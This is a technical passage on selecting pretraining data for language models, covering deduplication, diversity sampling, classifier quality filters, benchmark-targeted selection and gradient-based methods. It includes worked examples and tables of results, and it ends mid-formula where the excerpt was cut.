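Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, combined SemDeDup with the prototype score from the ImageNet experiments. They had looked through clusters of web pages and found some that consisted almost entirely of template text, such as automatically generated advertisements for Nike shoes. In such a cluster, the distance from the center reflects small changes to the template and says little about how unusual a page is. D4 therefore removes the copies first:

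1. Embed every document with a 125-million-parameter model.
2. Apply SemDeDup and keep 75% of the documents.
3. Cluster the remaining documents again.
4. Discard the documents closest to their cluster centers until the desired number remain.

To keep a quarter of the pool overall, the last step has to keep a third of what SemDeDup leaves. Tirumala and colleagues started with web text already deduplicated with MinHash, so any benefit was in addition to MinHash's. They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens chosen this way. It reached the same perplexity as a model trained on randomly chosen text in about 20% fewer steps, and at the end of training its average accuracy on 16 tasks was about two percentage points higher.

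The saving is smaller once the compute used for selection is counted. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* that the 20% saving corresponds to about 4,300 GPU hours (hours of work by one processor), and that computing the embeddings took about 888. The net saving was therefore about 3,412 hours. If 4,300 hours is a fifth of the ordinary run, the whole run takes about 21,500 hours, and the net saving is about 16%. D4's compute multiplier was about 1.25 before counting the embeddings and 1.19 after. A developer who trains several models on the same pool can reuse the embeddings and get closer to 1.25.

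D4 also did well when fresh text was limited. Tirumala and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models for 40 billion tokens each. On text from sources other than web crawls, two passes through 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 gave a perplexity of 16.10. One pass through 40 billion random tokens gave 16.27, and two passes through 20 billion random tokens gave 16.39. However, strict selection made perplexity worse on held-out web text. D4 had removed much of what is typical of the web, so its value depends on whether ordinary web pages are part of the target.

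### Duplicates that only larger models notice

What counts as a duplicate may depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 English web documents and altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, a document's gradient was often no closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated English document. In stronger models it was consistently closer to that of its translation, so for a strong enough model a translation is partly a repeat.

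They estimate the effect with a formula. If a training set has n documents that express K equally common meanings, it is worth about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent documents. Here ρ is the share of the variation between gradients that comes from meaning and not from surface form. Take 10 million documents with 1 million meanings. For a weak model with ρ = 0.1 they are worth about 5 million independent documents, and for a stronger one with ρ = 0.5 only about 1.7 million.

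Larger training sets contain more near-repeats. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents from an already deduplicated educational collection and measured how similar each was to its nearest neighbor. In samples of up to about a million documents, this similarity rose steadily with sample size. Beyond ten million, it rose much faster. In a collection of synthetic text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

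To measure the harm, they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Loss in the smallest models followed the usual scaling law even with small pools, but larger models did increasingly worse than the law predicted. This was partly because larger models trained for longer and so repeated the pool more often, but a formula based on repetition alone badly underestimated the damage in the worst case. A developer who tests a dataset only on small models could therefore miss the problem.

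In these runs, Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats as a stand-in for paraphrases and translations, because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise duplicates by meaning. The gradients support the idea that paraphrases and translations become more redundant as models improve. Any estimate of how much loss this causes in a large model is still an extrapolation, and estimates based on exact repeats are probably too high.

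### Selecting for variety

Instead of looking for pairs of similar documents, a program can favor documents unlike anything selected so far. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, do this with the leverage score

zᵀ(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹z

where z is the candidate's embedding, X holds the embeddings of the n documents already selected, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A candidate gets a high score if it points in a direction that is rare among the selected documents. For example, suppose that nine selected documents have the embedding (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Ignoring λ, another document at (1, 0) scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and another at (0, 1) scores 1/0.1, or 10. The program selects the highest scorers in small groups and updates the matrix after each group. This was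 up to 72 times faster than DiSF, an earlier diversity method that repeats a costly calculation for every candidate.

Ma and colleagues trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of web text. When each method kept half of the pool, leverage scores gave an average accuracy of 48.2% on seven tasks, compared with 47.8% for DiSF and 47.7% for random choice. When each kept 40%, the figures were 48.9%, 48.4% and 47.7%. The paper's headline gain of 1.31 points is over a method that selects text resembling Wikipedia and books, and that method did worse than random choice. The gain over random choice is modest, but the text selected by leverage scores covered more subjects. It included code-related pages that a widely used quality classifier discarded, and models trained on it did better on code.

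### When removing copies does harm

If copies were always waste, removing all of them would never hurt. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found a case where it did. They started with Li and colleagues' 3.8-trillion-token DCLM training set, which still contains many duplicates because Li and colleagues had searched for them only within separate parts of the data. From it they drew 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample:

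| Method | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates across the whole set, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample uniformly | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep only documents with at least seven copies, one copy each | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The first row confirms that training on many copies is bad. But uniform sampling also leaves few copies, because it takes only about 3.6% of the tokens. It differs from the second method mainly in which documents it keeps. A document with one copy has a 3.6% chance of appearing in the uniform sample, and a document with ten has about a 31% chance of appearing at least once. Removing duplicates first makes the chances equal. In this dataset, documents with many copies tended to be better, so equal chances produced a worse sample.

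One entry in these results may be a mistake. Fang and colleagues report the same two scores, 41.7 and 28.5, for a method that takes one copy of each of the most-copied documents, although their explanation implies that this method should do well. The last row of the table still supports the link between copying and quality, but it is less certain exactly how much removing duplicates first lowers scores.

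The often-copied shoe advertisements that Tirumala and colleagues found were nearly worthless. Copied pages in DCLM were probably more useful because its quality classifier had already removed most pages of that kind, so a larger share of those left were pages that people had chosen to repost. A developer can remove duplicates and still use the number of copies by counting them first. Fang and colleagues ranked documents by quality score and by number of copies, ordered them by the worse of the two ranks, and kept one copy of each of the best. This gave the highest scores in the experiment, 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU.

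The easiest way to detect over-deduplication is to train two small models on equal numbers of tokens, one on the deduplicated set and the other on a uniform sample of the original. If the model trained on the deduplicated set does worse, the program has probably removed useful signal along with the copies. Reading pairs just above the similarity threshold can also reveal whether the program treats different documents as the same. In the large web collection described in *CuraWeb* (2026), some clusters held hundreds of thousands of pages, up to 99.96% of them duplicates, but a fixed threshold also removed valuable technical pages. *CuraWeb* replaced the fixed threshold with a weighted vote for pairs with similarity between 0.90 and 1.00. It also helps to check the removed text by subject, since manuals, legal documents and code share a lot of standard wording without being interchangeable.

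### Has language pretraining beaten the power law?

None of these experiments shows language pretraining beating the power law. D4 comes closest, but its saving of about 20% could be a constant advantage that leaves the exponent unchanged. A larger exponent would make the advantage grow with scale. For example, if selection raised the exponent on data from 0.37 to 0.40, every tenfold increase in selected data would have the same effect as a twelvefold increase in ordinary data, and the advantage would grow by a fifth each time.

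Tirumala and colleagues report larger savings in larger models, as a better exponent would produce. However, they tested only three model sizes, and their 6.7-billion-parameter run used a single retention rate. Under Sorscher and colleagues' theory, a fixed retention rate eventually leads back to the ordinary power law. A direct test would select from a series of growing pools, keep a smaller fraction of each larger pool, and check whether loss fell faster than a power law in the number of tokens kept. It would also need a score that stayed accurate under very strict selection, and the ImageNet comparison suggests that such scores are hard to find even when every example is correctly labeled.

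## Scoring documents with a classifier

Most developers use a classifier to separate useful pages from useless ones, which removing duplicates doesn't do. The classifier is a small model that compares each document with text the developers already consider good. GPT-3's filter was an early example, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaMA, PaLM and DCLM among the later ones.

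### From examples to a threshold

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect positive examples, which are documents that seem worth imitating.
2. Draw an equal number of random documents from the pool as negative examples.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
4. Use it to give every document in the pool a score between 0 and 1.
5. Find the threshold that leaves the desired amount of text, and discard everything below it.

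The negative examples are drawn at random from the pool, so they include some good pages. A high score therefore means only that a document looks more like the positive examples than like the pool as a whole.

Many developers use fastText, a classifier fast enough to score trillions of tokens. It turns each word into a vector and averages the vectors. With two classes, this amounts to learning one number per word, averaging those numbers over the document, and converting the average *a* into the score 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Suppose fastText has learned 4 for "why", 2 for "sky", 1.5 for "blue" and 0 for "is" and "the". The phrase "why is the sky blue" averages 1.5 and scores 0.82. If fastText has learned −3, −4, −1, −2 and 0 for the words in "buy cheap shoes online now", that phrase averages −2 and scores 0.12. Such a classifier responds to vocabulary and style, so a false explanation scores about as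 well as a true one in similar words.

Here is a pool of ten documents, sorted by score:

| Document | Score | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 400 | 400 |
| B | 0.91 | 900 | 1,300 |
| C | 0.74 | 700 | 2,000 |
| D | 0.52 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| E | 0.31 | 700 | 3,700 |
| F | 0.18 | 2,000 | 5,700 |
| G | 0.09 | 800 | 6,500 |
| H | 0.05 | 1,200 | 7,700 |
| I | 0.02 | 800 | 8,500 |
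| J | 0.01 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

A developer who wants to keep 20% of the documents sets the threshold at 0.91 and keeps A and B, which contain only 13% of the tokens. To keep 20% of the tokens, the developer lowers the threshold to 0.74, which also lets in C. With a real pool, the developer scores a random sample, uses those scores to set the threshold, and applies it to the whole pool.

The share of tokens that a threshold keeps depends on the pool. If simple cleaning rules had already removed F to J, a threshold of 0.74 would keep 54% of the remaining tokens.

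### Choosing the positive examples

The positive examples for DCLM's classifier came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and replies. Li and colleagues chose this pair by testing candidate sets against benchmarks.

FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset from 2024, uses a large language model to rate the educational value of a sample of pages. A small model then learns to predict the ratings and scores the rest. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to rate professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate 500,000 documents on a five-point scale, with points for meeting specific criteria, and fine-tuned a much smaller model on the results.

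DSIR, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, selects text that matches a target collection such as Wikipedia. It gives each document x an importance weight

w(x) = p_target(h(x)) / p_pool(h(x))

where h(x) counts the document's words and short phrases, after a hash function has sorted them into a fixed number of bins. The numerator is the probability of those counts under a simple model of the target text, and the denominator is their probability under a similar model of the pool. Suppose the words in one bin are four times as common in the target as in the pool, and those in another bin are half as common. A document with two words from the first bin and one from the second has a weight of 4 × 4 × 0.5 = 8. Like GPT-3's filter, DSIR then draws documents at random, favoring those with higher weights.

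Zhuang and colleagues compared several of these methods on one pool, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens each time. The scores are average accuracies on three groups of tasks:

| Selection method | General knowledge | Commonsense reasoning | Reading comprehension | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| DSIR, aimed at books | 52.5 | 46.9 | 28.9 | 44.5 |
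| DSIR, aimed at Wikipedia | 54.9 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 43.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.8 | 45.5 | 31.1 | 45.8 |
| Random, 60 billion tokens | 56.0 | 44.9 | 31.5 | 45.7 |

Selecting data with the FineWeb-Edu classifier helped about as much as doubling the training tokens. The two DSIR runs used the same method with different targets. Targeting books improved commonsense reasoning but had no effect on general knowledge, while targeting Wikipedia improved general knowledge but hurt commonsense reasoning.

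The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers also have different strengths, despite similar average scores. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used each classifier to choose 30 billion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 31.2% with DCLM's classifier and 31.1% with FineWeb-Edu's. FineWeb-Edu led by three points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. DCLM led by four points on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, and FineWeb-Edu did slightly worse there than random selection.

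### Making the target explicit

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen et al., 2025) argues that every selection method has a target, even if nobody states it. Without one, there is no way to rank a mathematical proof against a poem or a news article. In practice, developers build a filter, train a model, look at its benchmark scores and adjust the filter, so the benchmarks become the target.

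Their own method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), uses the benchmarks directly:

1. Sample 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and compute an embedding for each. Do the same for more than 14,000 benchmark questions, taken from the training sets published alongside the tests.
2. For each question, rank all 10 million documents by similarity to it. A document's score is the best rank it gets for any question.
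3. Train a fastText classifier to tell the top 10% of these documents from the rest.
4. Score the whole pool with that classifier and keep the top 10% of tokens.

Scoring documents by their best rank favors a document that is very relevant to one question over one that is slightly relevant to many. Suppose one document ranks third for one question and five-millionth for two others, while a second document ranks 20,000th for all three. The first document scores higher under the best-rank rule, but the second scores higher if the logarithms of the ranks are averaged. In Mizrahi and colleagues' tests with 7-billion-parameter models, the best-rank rule gave an average accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 58.2% for a rule based on average relevance and 58.3% for merging all the questions into one average embedding.

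To reach the top 10%, a document had to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one question. The web contains few pages that closely resemble exam questions, so even these documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest question, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

Mizrahi and colleagues also trained a fastText classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. It was right 99.5% of the time, but the model trained on the data it selected had an average accuracy of only 59.7%. Exam questions are so easy to recognise that the classifier could succeed by learning their format, without learning which web pages are useful. BETR's classifier was right only 75% of the time because separating web pages from one another is harder. Replacing it with a 302-million-parameter language model raised classification accuracy to 82% but slightly lowered the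 trained model's score, which Mizrahi and colleagues could not explain.

#### The gains

To measure BETR's compute multiplier, researchers trained more than 500 models with budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs and fitted scaling laws to each dataset. They evaluated the models on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Easy. When BETR targeted those ten benchmarks, its multiplier was 2.1 over DCLM's classifier and 4.7 over unfiltered data. The 2.1 figure combines multipliers of 1.8 on DCLM's own web text and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC, a web dataset that includes 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Dividing 4.7 by 2.5 and by 1.8 suggests that DCLM's classifier alone has a multiplier of roughly 1.9 to 2.6 over unfiltered data.

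Filtering helped some tasks far more than others. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over unfiltered data was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, 5.2 for MMLU and 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. Facts about photosynthesis appear only on some pages, whereas almost any prose gives practice with pronouns.

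These multipliers assume unlimited text. Keeping 10% of Nemotron-CC leaves only 630 billion tokens, much less than a large developer would use. The best retention rate was also higher for larger compute budgets.

#### Benchmarks the filter never saw

Choosing data to resemble a benchmark and then reporting a better score on that benchmark proves little about general ability. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with 39 other benchmarks as the target, none of which overlapped with the original ten. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens of each selection from DCLM's web text:

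| Selection method | Accuracy on the ten benchmarks | Accuracy on the other 39 |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Compared with DCLM's classifier, targeting the ten tests raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. Targeting the 39 tests did about as well as DCLM's classifier on both sets. Matching that classifier is a good result for an automatic method, since Li and colleagues had to find their positive examples by hand. It also means that most of BETR's advantage over DCLM comes from knowing which tests will be used to evaluate the model.

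In shorter runs, choosing data to target a single benchmark gave much lower accuracy on another benchmark than targeting all ten together. A model trained on data targeting LAMBADA scored 75.5% on LAMBADA but 26.2% on MMLU, barely above guessing. One trained on data targeting MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 59.2% on LAMBADA. Targeting all ten gave 74.0% on LAMBADA and 48.9% on MMLU. When Mizrahi and colleagues added the 39 other benchmarks one at a time, accuracy on the original ten did not improve with the first five additions, then rose steadily.

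They also used BETR to target collections of text that people often regard as good. Average accuracy on the ten benchmarks was 56.0% with no filter and 55.9% when the target was English Wikipedia. Targeting code from GitHub lowered it to 52.3%. Targeting DCLM's forum answers and synthetic instructions raised it to 60.2%, and targeting a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems raised it to 60.4%.

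The selections also showed little sign of a common core of good pages. The two BETR selections and DCLM's, each made up of its top 10% of documents, had only 19% of their documents in common. DCLM's selection and the BETR selection aimed at the 39 benchmarks shared only 32% of their documents, yet produced almost equally capable models.

### What a quality score measures

Developers often describe classifier filtering as a substitute for more positive examples. If a million textbook pages are good but too few to train on, the classifier finds more pages like them. A model trained on the pages it finds should get better at predicting textbook pages.

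*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2026 ICML paper, shows that stricter filtering often doesn't make a model better at predicting the classifier's positive examples. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered web text, varying the fraction of text they kept and using five sets of positive examples. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, although accuracy eventually fell when the positive examples were mathematical web pages. They also measured each model's loss on the positive examples. As the filter became stricter, this loss fell and then rose for every set except the ARC-Easy questions. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the positive examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

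Let r be the probability of a document among the positive examples divided by its probability in the pool. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of positive examples and pool documents gives the document the score r/(1 + r), so ranking by score is the same as ranking by r. A document can rank high because it is common among the positive examples or because it is rare in the pool.

Suppose there are only four kinds of page:

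| Kind of page | Share of positive examples | Share of pool | r | Score | Share after keeping the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 | 10% |
| Forum answers | 45% | 9% | 5 | 0.83 | 90% |
| News | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Advertisements | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0% |

Unlike the positive examples, the filtered text has no news, and its share of forum answers is twice as large. Keeping only the top 1% would leave only explanations, and a model trained on those would poorly predict the 70% of positive examples that aren't explanations. DSIR's random draw would come close to the mix in the second column.

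Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They sorted one set of positive examples into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top group kept falling, while loss on the bottom group rose sharply. The classifier had in effect filtered the positive examples too, favoring those least like ordinary web text. These examples were also closest to ARC-Easy questions, which would explain why benchmark scores rose.

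They then tried CRISP, a method that, like DSIR, reproduces the mix of the positive examples. CRISP gave a lower loss on those examples than the classifier did. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy was lower than the classifier's when the positive examples were OpenOrca, a set of instructions and model-written answers, but higher when they were ARC-Easy questions. Matching the positive examples closely works better if they are exactly what the developer wants, but a collection such as OpenOrca is only a rough guide to that.

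They also tested whether filtered text could beat an unlimited supply of the positive examples. They filtered the pool with OpenOrca as the guide and kept the top 20%, which they treated as a new, very large high-quality set. They then used that set as the positive examples for a second classifier and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%.

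This evidence is weaker than it looks. The large set consists of pages from the pool that passed the first filter, so r is the same for all of them, and a perfect second classifier could not rank them. The actual second classifier's ranking must come from its errors, which probably favor the pages that the first classifier scored highest. The result may mainly show that keeping 1% works better than keeping 20%.

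Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of quality. One dataset is better conditioned than another if

loss on the dirty text after training on the clean text ≤ loss on the dirty text after training on the dirty text

Training on cleaner text can give a model a lower loss even on dirtier text, because real training is imperfect and cleaner text can be easier to learn from. With perfect training this would almost never happen, since dirty text should be the best preparation for dirty text. In one study, researchers created dirty text by shuffling the tokens of some documents. In most cases, training on a set with fewer shuffled documents gave a lower loss even on sets with more of them. But when a quality classifier selected the text, models trained on high-scoring pages had no general advantage on low-scoring ones.

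Failing this test undermines the idea that the classifier measures a general property called quality, but it doesn't make the filtered text bad, since few developers want a model that is good at predicting advertisements. The score depends on the positive examples and the pool as well as on the document. If forum answers made up half of the pool in the table above, their r would drop from 5 to 0.9, and the same page that had scored near the top would get an ordinary score.

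*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) had already cast doubt on the idea that quality is a single scale. Removing low-scoring text improved most categories of question answering by 1–6%, but it also made models more likely to produce toxic text. Removing high-scoring text instead also made toxic text more likely. If quality were one scale running from harmful to helpful, the two filters should have had opposite effects on toxicity.

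### Text that predicts ability

PreSelect, a method by Shum and colleagues, finds positive examples without anyone choosing a trusted collection. It builds on evidence that a model's loss on some texts predicts its abilities better than its loss on others. For example, a model's loss on GitHub code closely tracks its ability to write programs. Shum and colleagues guessed that text whose loss predicts ability is also good for training.

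Take N existing models, numbered from the lowest benchmark score to the highest, and let Cᵢ be model i's loss per character on a document. The document's predictive strength is

S = (number of pairs i < j with Cᵢ > Cⱼ) / (N(N − 1)/2)

which is the share of pairs in which the more capable model has the lower loss. Suppose four models, from weakest to strongest, have losses of 0.90, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.71. The stronger model has the lower loss in five of the six pairs, so S is 0.83. A random string would score about 0.5 on average, because the models' losses on it differ only by chance.

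Shum and colleagues took 300 documents from each of the 3,000 most common websites in the pool and measured the loss of six Llama models on all 900,000. They used about 200,000 documents with the highest scores and 200,000 with the lowest to train a fastText classifier, which then scored the rest of the pool. Three-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 39.5% accuracy with their method (PreSelect), 37.8% with DCLM's classifier and 34.7% with random selection.

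The PreSelect paper also reports a tenfold saving in compute. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by PreSelect scored 33.4%, while one trained on 300 billion random tokens scored 31.3%. This comparison overstates the benefit of selection, because 300 tokens per parameter is far beyond the compute-optimal ratio, and most of the extra training did little good. By the same measure, DCLM's classifier would also save about tenfold, since a model trained on 30 billion tokens it selected scored 31.2%. Mizrahi and colleagues' comparison, which adjusted model size to the compute budget, implied a saving of only about twofold.

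Scoring the sample also takes compute. If the documents average 1,000 tokens and the six models average 20 billion parameters, scoring takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, slightly more than training the small model on 30 billion tokens. Including this compute would reduce the saving for the first model from tenfold to between fourfold and fivefold, though later models could reuse the classifier.

PreSelect still has a target, the average of the 12 benchmarks used to rank the Llama models. Those models come from one family and differ largely in size, so a high score may partly identify text that larger models handle better. That could be useful, but it is narrower than predicting general ability.

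### A written specification

A developer can also describe useful training text in writing and have a language model apply the description. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) introduces Generative Curation, in which the model reads a web page's raw HTML along with a specification in ordinary language. It then either rewrites the page as clean training text or discards it. This replaces both the HTML text extractor and the quality classifier.

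Generative Curation produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same crawled pages. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on each pipeline's output and compared their loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. Models trained on Generative Curation's data did better than those trained on either of the other datasets, by up to 12.9%.

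DCLM keeps about 1.6% of its pool, so 13.5 times as much would be about a fifth. A filter that keeps that much mostly removes bad pages, as Nait Saada and colleagues recommend. However, the result does not show that DCLM's classifier rejected too much, because Generative Curation also changes the text of the pages it keeps. Some of the improvement may come from removing menus and repairing broken formatting.

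Running a large model over the whole web would take too much compute, so Liang trained three small models to imitate it. FastText runs first, followed by models with 26 million and 68 million parameters. Their combined decisions about which pages to keep matched the large model's 94.6% of the time. The data they selected lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3–9.1% for the two larger model sizes. Atlantic-CC, the public dataset made this way, has 17.1 trillion tokens.

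A written specification is easier to inspect and revise than a set of positive examples. If the filter is discarding recipes, a developer can read the specification and see whether it mentions them. Someone still has to choose the target by deciding what goes into the specification.

### Signs that a filter has gone wrong

A filter can raise benchmark scores by increasing the share of test questions in the training data. Pages that reprint exam questions with their answers closely resemble the explanations and instructions that developers use as positive examples. If one token in 100,000 in the pool comes from such pages, and the filter keeps half of those pages but only 1.6% of all tokens, their share rises to one token in 3,200. Godey and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaperon* that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination in open English and French datasets.

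The usual remedy is to search for matching runs of words. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pipeline that drops any document sharing 13 consecutive words with a benchmark answer, which removed 13.7 billion tokens. Counting the matches before and after filtering shows whether the filter concentrates them. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models on DCLM's web text with and without the matching documents. Average accuracy was 62.5% with them and 62.3% without them, so leakage explained little of BETR's gain on that dataset. They did not remove matches from Nemotron-CC, because searching for exact words can't find test questions that a model has rephrased. The 2.5 multiplier there is therefore less certain.

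Losing a subject or a dialect is harder to notice, since the average benchmark score may still go up. A fastText classifier learns to lower a page's score for words that are common in the pool but rare in the positive examples. If none of the positive examples are in Nigerian English, words characteristic of it will count against a page, however good the page is. A whole subject can also suffer, as when the quality classifier in Ma and colleagues' experiments discarded code-related pages. A developer can check for such losses by labeling a sample of the pool by subject, region and variety of language, then calculating what share of each group the filter keeps. If it keeps 10% of all pages but 1% of those in some group, someone should read that group's rejected pages before accepting the loss.

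Avoiding a single threshold for all documents can limit the damage. The pipeline that Held describes sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, and sets a separate sampling rate for each of the 200 combinations. Low-scoring pages on a rare topic can then stay in the training set. Held also argues for keeping some lower-quality text because much of the input a model receives in use will be messy.

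Finally, the gains may appear only on the tasks that shaped the filter. When Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at ten benchmarks, it clearly improved results on those ten but not on the other 39. They note that some selection methods were tuned on only one or two tasks, where the same problem could easily be missed. To detect it, a developer needs to set aside some benchmarks before choosing the positive examples and test on them only after the filter is final. If the developer then changes the filter because of disappointing scores, the next test needs new benchmarks, since the old ones have influenced the filter.

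## Estimating a document's effect before the main run

Some methods estimate how much training on a document would change the model's loss on the target, rather than checking whether the document resembles good text. The main model hasn't been trained yet, so these methods use smaller or earlier models and assume that the estimate carries over to the main one.

### Predicting loss from the choice of data

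Ilyas, Park and colleagues set out one approach in *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the list of examples it trained on. The linear version gives each example i a weight wᵢ and adds up the weights of the examples in the training set S:

predicted loss = Σ wᵢ, over the examples i in S

To choose data this way, a developer would:

1. Draw many random subsets of the pool, all of the same size.
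2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the target.
3. Use linear regression to find the weights that best predict those losses.
4. Keep the examples with the lowest weights.

Suppose the pool has four examples, the developer wants the best two, and four training runs give these results:

| Training set | Target loss |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 |
| A and C | 2.7 |
| B and C | 2.8 |
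| A and D | 3.1 |

The first three runs give weights of 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.5 for C, and the fourth gives D a weight of 1.9. The weights predict a loss of 3.2 for B and D and 3.4 for C and D, two pairs nobody has trained on. The developer keeps A and B, which have the lowest weights. All the weights are positive because every training set has two examples, so only the differences between weights matter.

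Real losses vary from run to run, so a real regression needs far more runs. On CIFAR-10 photographs, linear datamodels almost perfectly predicted the outputs of networks trained on new random subsets. To measure the true outputs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each subset and averaged their outputs. Fitting the datamodels' weights took at least thousands of further runs, which is impractical for language models.

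*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) applied datamodels to language models using a shortcut called TRAK. It computed the gradient of every example in the pool on four 125-million-parameter models. TRAK assumes that a model's output changes linearly as its parameters move away from their final values. Under this assumption, training becomes logistic regression with the gradients as inputs, and for logistic regression an influence function accurately predicts the effect of leaving out one example. DsDm uses these predictions as the datamodel's weights, so it never trains on random subsets, but its weights are influence estimates and have the errors of such estimates.

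### Measured effect against resemblance

The DsDm pool was C4, a public web dataset that simple rules had already cleaned, cut into 217 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. The target combined LAMBADA with SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and Jeopardy, a set of trivia questions. Engstrom and colleagues compared DsDm with SemDeDup and with two methods that look for "high-quality" text, DSIR and a classifier like GPT-3's. Those two looked for text resembling Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText. Averaging the published scores on 15 other benchmarks gives:

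| Selection method | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DsDm | 1.3 billion | 38.3% |
| SemDeDup | 1.3 billion | 36.4% |
| Random | 1.3 billion | 36.3% |
| Classifier | 1.3 billion | 35.6% |
| DSIR | 1.3 billion | 35.2% |
| Random, twice the compute | 1.8 billion | 38.3% |

Training on text that resembled the high-quality sources gave slightly worse results than training on random text. Neither the classifier nor DSIR beat random selection even when aimed at DsDm's three target tasks. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that selecting by resemblance yields cleaner text but less variety. Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar result in one case, where aiming BETR at Wikipedia brought no improvement over unfiltered text. The results on C4 don't count against every classifier, because C4 had already lost much of its worst text and DCLM's classifier, which uses different positive examples,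 clearly beats unfiltered data.

DsDm matched the performance of random selection while using half the compute, a compute multiplier of two. However, the whole gain came from the six benchmarks on reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to SQuAD and Jeopardy. On the other nine, DsDm averaged 0.2 points below random selection. A set of benchmarks with less question answering would have produced a smaller multiplier.

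The text that DsDm chose often looked useless. With SQuAD as the target, DSIR picked passages about the Greek Bible and the Soviet government, while DsDm picked an advertisement for leather sofas containing a question and a dictionary entry that ended in repetitive nonsense. The examples that DsDm ranked lowest also often contained questions and answers, yet training on them was worse than training on random text. Engstrom and colleagues compare these lowest-ranked examples to mislabeled ones. A developer could not easily find these differences, or check the ranking, by reading the text.

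By the 6ND rule, computing the gradients for the whole pool on four models takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and DsDm saved the same amount, so selection used over three times as much compute as it saved. In a larger run, selection would save more compute than it used. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, computing the gradients would add only about 11% to the training compute.

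### Data selection as optimal control

DsDm uses the gradients of finished models, although an example's value changes during training. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, try to account for the path that training takes. Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time, such as a rocket. In their method, PDS, the system is the model's parameters θ, and the controls are weights γ on the training examples. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The aim is to

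choose γ to minimise J(θ₁) + J(θ₂) + … + J(θ_T)

where J is the target loss and T is the number of training steps. Adding up the loss at every step favors data that lowers it early.

A theorem called Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that the best weights must satisfy. They favor the examples with the highest values of

Σₜ λₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(xₙ, θₜ)

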